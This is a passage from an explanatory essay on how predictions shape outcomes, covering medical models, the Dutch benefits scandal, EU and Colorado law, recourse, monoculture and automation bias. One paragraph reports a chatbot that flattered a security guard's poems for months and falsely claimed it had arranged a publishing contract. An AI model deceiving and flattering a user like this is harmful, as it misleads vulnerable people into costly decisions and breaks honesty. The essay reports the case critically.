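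These percentages are relative to the usual number of clicks. If 50 out of 100 searches normally led to a click on the top result, a fall of 42 percent would leave 29, and the search engine's performative power would be at least 0.21. It could be higher because a company could make much bigger changes than swapping two results. The order was random, so the experiment is good evidence that position itself causes clicks, but it involved few people and measured only a minor choice. Someone who clicks on the first of two equally good pages has lost nothing, and we can't tell from the clicks how often people missed a page they would have preferred.

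### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors often use predictions to decide whom to treat, so a medical prediction can affect whether the patient recovers. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can harm patients and appear more accurate as a result. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is now withholding the treatment from the patients it helps most.

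Suppose there are 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. With slow-growing tumours, 60 percent survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 40 percent survive with it and 20 percent without it. When patients with fast-growing tumours stop getting radiotherapy, 100 more of them die within six months. The model nevertheless becomes more accurate, because the gap between the two groups' survival rates grows from 20 to 40 percentage points, which makes survivors easier to pick out. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises from 60 to 71 percent.

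Accuracy can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors start giving a drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, many of those patients never have a heart attack and the model looks less accurate. A hospital that dropped models when their accuracy fell could lose the useful ones.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in accuracy means in a simple case, where a hospital used to treat everyone or no one and now decides by a single yes-or-no fact about the patient. When the hospital now treats only patients with a good outlook, a rise in accuracy means that the model did harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, but good if it used to treat no one. Readers therefore cannot interpret the change in accuracy unless they know what doctors did before.

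They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for deciding on treatment. If treatment decisions based on the model change how a group of patients fares, the group's old survival rate is no longer correct. So if the model is still correct, those decisions have not changed patients' outcomes. The lender's stable scores would fail this test, because they are much too high for the years before the lender used them.

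The radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical, and the proofs show that such harm is possible, not that it is common. Doctors do use predictions this way, however. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how similar harm could arise with a form of life support that takes over the work of the lungs. If a hospital refuses it to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10 percent, some stem-cell transplant patients may lose access and die more often as a result. The machines may later improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital will have no new cases to learn this from.

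*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because a model predicts death, and he dies. The prophecy was transformative if he would have lived with treatment, and operative if he would have died anyway. The hospital's records show a correct prediction in both cases, so even when the prophecy is only operative, doctors can lose the chance to learn whether treatment would have saved the patient.

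A model that retrains on records of outcomes its earlier predictions influenced will become more confident for no good reason. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving those outcomes less weight and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a bad forecast. This should help, but those patients may not be a fair sample, because their doctors may have ignored the forecast after noticing something hopeful about them. A randomized trial avoids this problem, but few people would agree to assign dying patients to treatment at random unless doctors were really unsure whether it worked.

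### Warnings that are supposed to be wrong

Many institutions predict outcomes that they hope to prevent. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that predict which patients will soon return after discharge. A high score leads to extra follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient stays at home and the prediction turns out to be false. Schools use early warning systems in the same way to find students who may drop out.

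When a flagged student graduates, it is hard to tell whether the warning brought her the help she needed or the model was wrong about her. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that adds the prediction itself to the facts used to explain the outcome. If warnings help, then among students with similar records, those rated as higher risk should drop out less often than their records suggest. In 2023, Perdomo and three colleagues applied this method to the dropout warnings that schools use across Wisconsin.

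Students with identical records normally get identical scores, so there are no matching students with different scores to compare. Randomness in the scores would solve this problem. Scores that come in a few broad categories can also solve it, because two very similar students may then be placed in different categories.

Success creates another problem, because the data used to improve the model then come from people it has already affected. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. Job centres in many countries predict who will be out of work for a long time and offer those people scarce places on training courses. Suppose Germany tried a new model in Bavaria and wanted to know how well it would work nationwide. Rodemann and colleagues calculate a limit on how far the model's accuracy could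 differ between Bavaria and the whole country. This limit rises as job centres use predictions to send more people on courses. It describes the worst case, so the actual difference may be much smaller. Still, as an agency does more to change people's prospects, it can be less sure of learning about them from the same data.

### Does accuracy show that people are being determined?

In *Prophecy* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz claims that when predictions about people become more accurate, this shows that people are being determined. If she is right, better predictions are evidence of lost control, and progress in predictive algorithms should alarm people even when nobody can point to a particular harm.

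Group B fits her claim well. As the lender's score rises from 0 to 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and finally 0.80, its squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.28, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.16. The lender is doubling these customers' default rate, but someone who saw only the errors would think it was learning more about them.

In group A, however, the same process makes the score less accurate. Its error rises from 0.10 to 0.16 as its influence grows, although the lender is again doubling the default rate. Perdomo's example of the forecast that is always off by 0.01 is more extreme, because the forecaster has almost complete control over the outcome and could reduce the squared error to 0.01 by announcing either 0 or 1. Yet the calibrated forecasts, which are close to one half, have an error of about 0.25, no better than forecasting one half for every case. Warnings that prevent what they predict also influence people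 strongly while becoming less accurate.

Accuracy can also rise when a prediction has no influence. When researchers ran Google's system on old British mammograms, it found more cancers than the first human reader had, and it can't have caused any of them. The life2vec model was also better than earlier methods at predicting deaths that were already in Danish records. In such cases the improvement comes entirely from learning. Véliz's defenders could fairly reply that old records of loans and bail may reflect earlier predictions, as when a bank's files show the effects of the interest rates it once charged, but this objection is weak for tumours.

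Being predictable is also different from being controlled. A tenant who has paid her rent on time for 20 years is very easy to predict, because she cares about paying it. However accurate the forecast is, she still controls whether she pays, because that depends on her choice. If she decided to stop, the forecast would be wrong.

Véliz's inference therefore fails as a general rule, because we can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether an algorithm has learned what people will do or steered them into doing it. Finding out requires changing the prediction and seeing whether people's behavior changes with it, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did with search results. Her worry still holds in a narrower form, because a firm that profits from accurate predictions and can influence the people it predicts has a reason to make them more predictable. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform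 could do this by rewarding creators for consistency, since it is easier to forecast the audience for a channel that makes the same kind of video every week.

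## What control does a person have over a prediction made about them?

An applicant denied a loan because of a risk score might ask for a person to decide, demand the reasons and dispute them, or improve her finances and apply again. How much these steps help depends on the law, the model, and whether other lenders use the same model. Such steps did little for the tens of thousands of Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly treated as fraudsters.

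### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of many parents' childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. In 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, began scoring applications with a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model estimated how likely an application was to be inaccurate. It was self-learning, so it could adjust to new cases without anyone programming the change. A civil servant did extra checks on the riskiest applications but got no explanation of their scores.

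One input to the Dutch tax office's algorithm was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that this gave people of other nationalities higher risk scores. According to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, single parents and parents on low incomes also got higher scores from 2016 onward. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the authority was up to twice as likely to single out parents of foreign descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Removing the citizenship question might not have closed this gap, because a model can get much the same information from a postcode.

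An extra check need not do anyone much harm, but the rules that followed it were harsh. Officials treated small errors, such as a missing signature, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's allowance. If they decided that parents had cheated on purpose, they refused repayment in instalments. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes how Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children, received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her allowance since 2008, a total of more than €100,000. Parents could appeal, but many never found out what they had supposedly done wrong, and until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the practice of reclaiming the full allowance.

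A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, though Rutte also led the next one. The state promised €30,000 to each parent it had wronged. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of data on dual nationality. Profiling continued, and in May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

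The scandal was only partly the work of an algorithm, though people often describe it that way. Leysner received her letter before the tax authority introduced the model, so the model can't have picked her out. The repayment rules, and the courts that upheld them, would have ruined families however officials chose whom to check, but the model helped determine which families were ruined. A human reviewer may offer little protection against such a model, because a civil servant who doesn't know why it flagged an application can hardly tell whether the suspicion is reasonable.

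### Refusing an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. An institution may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person contest the decision, give their view and have a human intervene.

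The word "solely" leaves a large loophole. A credit agency can say that it only calculates scores and that the bank decides. The bank can say that an employee approved each refusal, even if the employee always followed the score. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused a German applicant a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy, explained its method only in general terms, and argued that the decision was the bank's. The bank, which had not calculated the score, could not have explained it.

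In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. It also held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition, so an institution can break it even if the person never objects.

The ruling does not help someone whose lender gives the score only modest weight, and it might not have helped the Dutch parents. In their case, the model's score led to a check, and a civil servant then decided whether to reclaim the money. A lawyer could argue that the civil servant drew strongly on the score, but would have to prove it.

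Refusing the machine can also be a mistake, as it might be for a low-risk defendant facing a harsh bail judge. The right to a human decision is valuable to people who think the model has missed something about them, but it doesn't guarantee that the human will notice it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, left Article 22 unchanged. The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026. It must still negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing article remains the law as of December 2026.

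### Getting reasons and disputing them

People can't contest a score effectively without knowing what produced it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how much they are entitled to learn, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because her credit was too weak according to an automated assessment. The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. The agency could not do this just by handing over a complex formula, but it might be able to do so by telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

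The court also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that wants to keep part of its method secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. This is a real improvement on SCHUFA's general outline, but the customer still has to ask, and may have to sue. The Austrian customer's dispute over a cheap phone contract went to the EU's highest court.

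The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the organizations that build and use "high-risk" systems, so it depends less on individuals bringing cases. These include systems for judging creditworthiness, screening job applicants, and granting or reclaiming public benefits. Developers must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical records, make the systems suitably accurate and make human oversight possible. An institution that uses such a system to help decide about people must tell them so. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before they start using one.

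Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as credit, hiring and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
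| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A lender that buys a scoring system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as nobody changes its design much.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. They can ask an institution what role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them, and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, points out that this right applies even when a human makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 covers only fully automated ones. Article 86 seems to have taken effect in August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it. But it is unclear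 whether anyone can use the right yet, because the amendment did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

American law on the subject varies by state. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in a May summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the new law.

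The Colorado law goes further than Article 22 in one respect, because it covers any system that materially influences an important decision, even if a person makes it. Within 30 days, anyone who gets a bad result must receive a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it. They can have false personal data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the power to overturn it, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the system's output.

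But the institution has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it need not correct a prediction or a score. A borrower can have a wrongly listed missed payment fixed, but if every entry in her file is right, she can't use the right to correction to change a score she thinks is absurd. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from an American privacy group, objects that many industries are exempt and that individuals can't sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take four-tenths of one full-time job. The law also exempts technology for preventing fraud, so a system like the Dutch model would arguably fall outside it.

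### Changing the result by changing oneself

A rejected applicant may care less about why she failed than about what would get her accepted. Computer scientists call this algorithmic recourse, and define it as the cheapest change to a person's features that flips the decision. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu set out a method for finding it in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019). If *x* is the applicant's present record, *f* the scoring model and *t* the cut-off, the task is to

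minimize cost(*x*, *x*′) over all *x*′ in *A*(*x*), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*

Here *x*′ is a possible new record, *A*(*x*) is the set of records the applicant could reach, and the cost measures how hard it would be to reach *x*′.

Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of yearly income, subtracts two points for each $1,000 of card debt, and subtracts 15 points for any past bankruptcy. It lends to people with at least 20 points. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes $6,000 and once went bankrupt has 40 − 12 − 15 = 13 points. She could gain the seven points she needs by earning $7,000 more or by repaying $3,500. If each $1,000 of extra income takes her ten weeks of effort and each $1,000 of repayment takes eight, the raise would take 70 weeks and the repayment 28, so her recourse is to repay $3,500. Without the bankruptcy she would already have 28 points, but she can't undo it, so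 no record without it belongs to *A*(*x*).

A retired man with a fixed pension of $34,000, no debts and an old bankruptcy has 19 points, one short of the threshold. He has no recourse, because nothing he can change would raise his score. The New York bail algorithm would also leave every defendant without recourse, because none of the facts it used can improve between the arrest and the hearing.

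The features that people can change may also affect one another. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises her income, but she loses points if the lender rewards long service with one employer. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in 2021 that recourse methods should therefore recommend actions and work out their consequences, instead of assuming that the applicant can change each feature separately.

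Even good advice can go out of date. The woman with the card debt spends 28 weeks repaying $3,500 and reaches exactly 20 points. If the lender has meanwhile retrained its model and moved the cut-off to 22, it will turn her down again. This weakness is built into the method, because the easiest change that works usually leaves a person right at the cut-off, where a small revision to the model can lead to another rejection.

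In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed looking for changes that would still work under a range of plausible future models. These changes are harder for the applicant to make. If the lender's cut-off might rise as high as 25, the woman would have to repay all $6,000, which would take 48 weeks instead of 28.

A lender's advice may itself be the reason it retrains its model. For example, so many applicants might pay off their cards by borrowing from relatives that low card debt is no longer a sign of a safe borrower. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a year. It would then risk lending to some people who had improved their scores without becoming more likely to repay, so lenders would presumably hesitate to make that promise.

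### When everyone uses the same model

An applicant with no recourse at one lender can try another, unless the other lender uses the same model. Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. Suppose five lenders each reject 30 percent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the share rejected by all five is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243

or about 0.24 percent. If they all use one model with one cut-off, the share is 30 percent. Out of 10,000 applicants, 24 would find no lender in the first case and 3,000 in the second, though each lender rejects just as many people as before. An auditor who examined the lenders one at a time would see no difference.

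The gap would be smaller in practice. Lenders who judge separately still look at the same facts, so their decisions are never fully independent. Suppose half of the applicants are weak and face a 50 percent chance of rejection at each lender, while the other half face a 10 percent chance. Each lender would still reject 30 percent overall, but about 1.6 percent of applicants would be rejected by all five, more than six times the share under independence, even though the lenders share no model. Lenders who do share a model may also choose different cut-offs. If their rejection rates were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, only the 10 percent rejected by the most lenient lender would be rejected by all five.

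Shared rejections can also be right. If an applicant can't afford a loan, it's good that all five lenders notice. The danger is that all five make the same mistake. If lenders decide independently, an applicant whom one misjudges still has several more chances.

There is good evidence that machine learning systems make the same mistakes. Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial systems for recognizing images, speech and text in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). They found some inputs that every available system got wrong. When one company improved its system, it mostly fixed errors on inputs that a competitor already got right, so the number of inputs that every system got wrong hardly fell.

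Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had four options, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. An employer that switches to a rival company's product to avoid monoculture may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

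Neither study observed real lenders or employers rejecting real people, and there is much less direct evidence about those decisions. FICO, the leading American credit-scoring company, says 90 percent of top US lenders use its scores, but lenders set their own cut-offs and add their own data. The true figure for people shut out by mistake is probably well above the figure for independent lenders and well below the figure for a single shared model.

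Some applicants may even gain from a shared model. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg studied a theoretical job market in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024). When all employers used the same ranking, more applicants got their first choice of job, and those able to send many applications had less of an advantage. But employers generally hired worse candidates, because they had no other opinion to correct the ranking's mistakes. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared ranking affects who goes without a job, but not how many people do. Loans are different, because five lenders using the same model can all turn away people whom any of them could have served profitably.

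### Are people really free to choose?

European law can allow an automated decision when the person it affects explicitly consents. Nobody forces a loan applicant to consent, but if every lender requires it, an applicant who refuses can't get a loan.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that choice can be hollow even when people have plenty of options and feel no pressure. Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, for whom it means facing a life-changing and largely irreversible decision as one's own, aware of the other life one is giving up. People can also drift into a new life through small steps, or convert to one in a way that overrides their judgement. Ji thinks AI systems can lead people to drift or convert while they appear to opt.

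The argument starts from the claim that nobody can fully judge a life-changing choice in advance, because living with it may change what they value. A system can estimate a student's chance of getting a job as a programmer, but not whether she will be glad to have become one. By presenting a ranking or a probability, it makes an open question look settled. It may also have limited which futures she considered, by making some look realistic before she had thought about what she wanted. Ji objects that recourse comes too late to help with this, because it gives people steps for reaching a goal without addressing how it became their goal.

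Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and sent him to a meeting that never took place. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. Ji worries most about people like him, who have few trusted advisers and would be harmed most by spending years on the wrong path. Ji wants systems designed to disclose what they can't predict, fit their guidance to people's actual circumstances, and keep alternatives visible. Ji also wants institutions to offer second chances to people misled by a recommendation.

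A lot of human guidance would also fail this standard. Careers advisers speak with more confidence than they should too, and few people have ever chosen a career with full knowledge of the alternatives. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but thinks AI is especially dangerous because it can turn a vague hope into a finished plan so quickly. This is an empirical claim, and Ji supports it with cases and philosophical argument, not measurements. We don't need a new concept to explain what went wrong in the guard's story, because the chatbot told him things that were false.

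The people Ji worries about may also have the most to gain from chatbots. A teenager whose family knows nothing about universities can ask a chatbot which courses exist, what they cost and what graduates go on to do, and may end up with more real options. Researchers could test this by giving such advice to some students and not others, then comparing how many options each group considers and how readily they change their minds. Ji's case is stronger where institutions act on the prediction. The teenager can still apply to medical school if a chatbot tells her she is not suited to medicine, but she can't enrol if the school rejects her because of the same prediction.

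## Why do people follow machine advice that is wrong?

A right to human review offers little protection if the reviewer accepts whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists first studied this tendency, called automation bias, in aircraft cockpits.

### Errors in the cockpit

By the early 1990s computers were doing much of the flying on airliners, partly because human error had caused so many accidents. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago suspected that crews would use the computer's output as a shortcut, look at their instruments less, and make new kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, for example by shutting down a healthy engine because a computer reports a fire. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

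*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when a reading on the gauges or map required a response. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions on six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

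They didn't do this because they overrated the aid. It announced 94 percent of events, and they guessed that it announced 81 percent.

Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is slack monitoring by someone who assumes all is well. A night guard who stops watching the cameras because nothing ever happens is complacent, even though no machine has misled him. Skitka's students who worked without the aid watched the same gauges and missed almost nothing, so the aided group's omissions came from having the aid and not from general inattention. Automation bias is harder to separate from complacency about the aid itself.

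Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have seen, whatever its source. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 65 guessed that African countries made up 45 percent of the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 10 guessed 25 percent. A doctor can anchor on an AI's estimate by shifting their own estimate partway towards it. Cognitive surrender is the other extreme, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

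### How researchers measure the bias

If a doctor and an AI give the same answer on 95 of 100 scans, the doctor may have copied most of her answers from the AI, or she may have read every scan carefully and agreed because both are usually right. Even when both are wrong, the scan might have misled her into the same mistake without the AI. Researchers therefore record her judgement before she sees the AI's answer and compare it with her final one.

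| First judgement | Machine's output | Final judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She rejected bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | She accepted good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She rejected good advice |

The measured rate of automation bias depends on which cases researchers include. Suppose a doctor judges 100 scans, and on 20 of them she is right at first but the AI is wrong. If she switches to the AI's answer on seven of those 20, the rate is 7 percent of all scans but 35 percent of the scans on which she could have made this error. People also change their minds without any advice, especially on hard cases. To measure this, researchers need a control group that judges each case twice without the machine.

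This method can't detect omissions, because the machine gives no output to follow. Researchers have to detect those by comparing people with and without the aid on the same events, as Skitka did.

### Pathologists, annotators and cadets

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) applied the measure to 28 pathology specialists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

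In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7 percent, a specialist who was right at first switched to match a wrong AI. In 29 others, a specialist who was wrong at first switched to match a correct AI. By this count, the switches did slightly more harm than good. Yet the specialists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. Earlier medical studies found similar rates of automation bias, 6 to 11 percent. But nobody in this experiment repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 might have switched anyway.

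Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring. The usual measure is the weight of advice,

*W* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A specialist who first says 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a variant of this measure, Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51, which they call moderate anchoring.

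If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their average is usually better than either, so a weight of about one half is not clearly a bias. The variant also ignores the direction of the change, so a specialist who paid no attention to the AI but gave a somewhat different answer the second time would still score above zero. The effect of the time limit is more informative. The limit raised the score from 0.48 to 0.54. It did not make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger.

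*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bigger experiment, in which 2,784 online workers checked figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables in the companies' reports. The figures carried an AI label, but the researchers had prepared them and planted the errors. Some workers only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes extra effort. The experiment did show that, but the extra effort also led workers to reject fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent for workers who didn't have to make it.

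Workers who liked AI missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a survey that fewer than half of the workers took, and they could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the workers may explain the result. They also had no group that worked without suggestions, and some of the missed errors probably had nothing to do with automation bias. Workers caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

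*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

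Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the gap, though they accept that they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent correct in practice rounds, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. People who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

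Both groups changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to any adviser.

### When people reject good advice

In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew rejected its output.

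Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this kind of behaviour algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on human judgement for forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and could earn money for accuracy. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

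In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. They asked people to estimate quantities, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought the same advice came from other people.

These results are compatible because Logg's participants mostly had no chance to see the algorithm fail. They were also comparing it with other advisers, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own.

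Professionals often seem to reject too much machine advice. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, cites a study of a bail court in which Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Perhaps the other 10 percent could recognize the well-founded exceptions that Grove and Meehl thought might exist.

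The West Point experiment is weaker evidence of aversion to AI advice than it first appears. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Only about half of the advice was correct, so this would mean that people rejected nearly all the correct advice. But the figure seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

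### What decides whether people follow or refuse

People become less willing to use a machine after seeing it err, but they have to notice the error. Beck and colleagues gave half of their workers three wrong figures at the start and the other half three right ones, but this did not change how they treated later figures. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, report that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. The difference may arise because Beck's workers had to spot the mistakes for themselves, whereas Dietvorst's participants learned how the model's forecasts had turned out.

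Experts rely less on machines, which protects them from bad advice but can also lead them to discount good advice. In the pathology study, Rosbach and colleagues estimated that specialists with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower on a reliance scale from 0 to 1 than those with fewer than five. Logg and her colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

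People's sense of responsibility can affect how many errors they make with automation. When Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights, making some of them answerable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots in either group who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Skitka also found that students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

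Being watched can also make people reject help they need. Almog paid 220 people to identify blurred pictures, with a bonus that depended only on accuracy. After a first guess, each person saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone joined a short video call at the end, and half knew that a researcher would use it to compare their use of the AI with other people's. That half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. An employee may refuse good advice for a similar reason, to avoid looking lazy. But Almog also cites evidence from Alex Albright that a recommendation can protect judges from blame when they make a visible mistake, which would be a reason to follow it.

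Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found in 2023 that people follow an algorithm more if they see its advice before forming their own view. Studies in which participants make their own judgement first may therefore underestimate automation bias in workplaces where people see the machine's answer from the start.

### Does following wrong advice mean losing control?

A hypothetical doctor would judge 85 of 100 scans correctly on her own, while her AI judges 95 correctly. She would have correctly judged four of the five scans the AI gets wrong. If she can't tell which five they are, her best policy is to follow the AI every time. She then shows automation bias on all four of those scans, but she avoids 14 mistakes she would have made alone, so her total falls from 15 to five.

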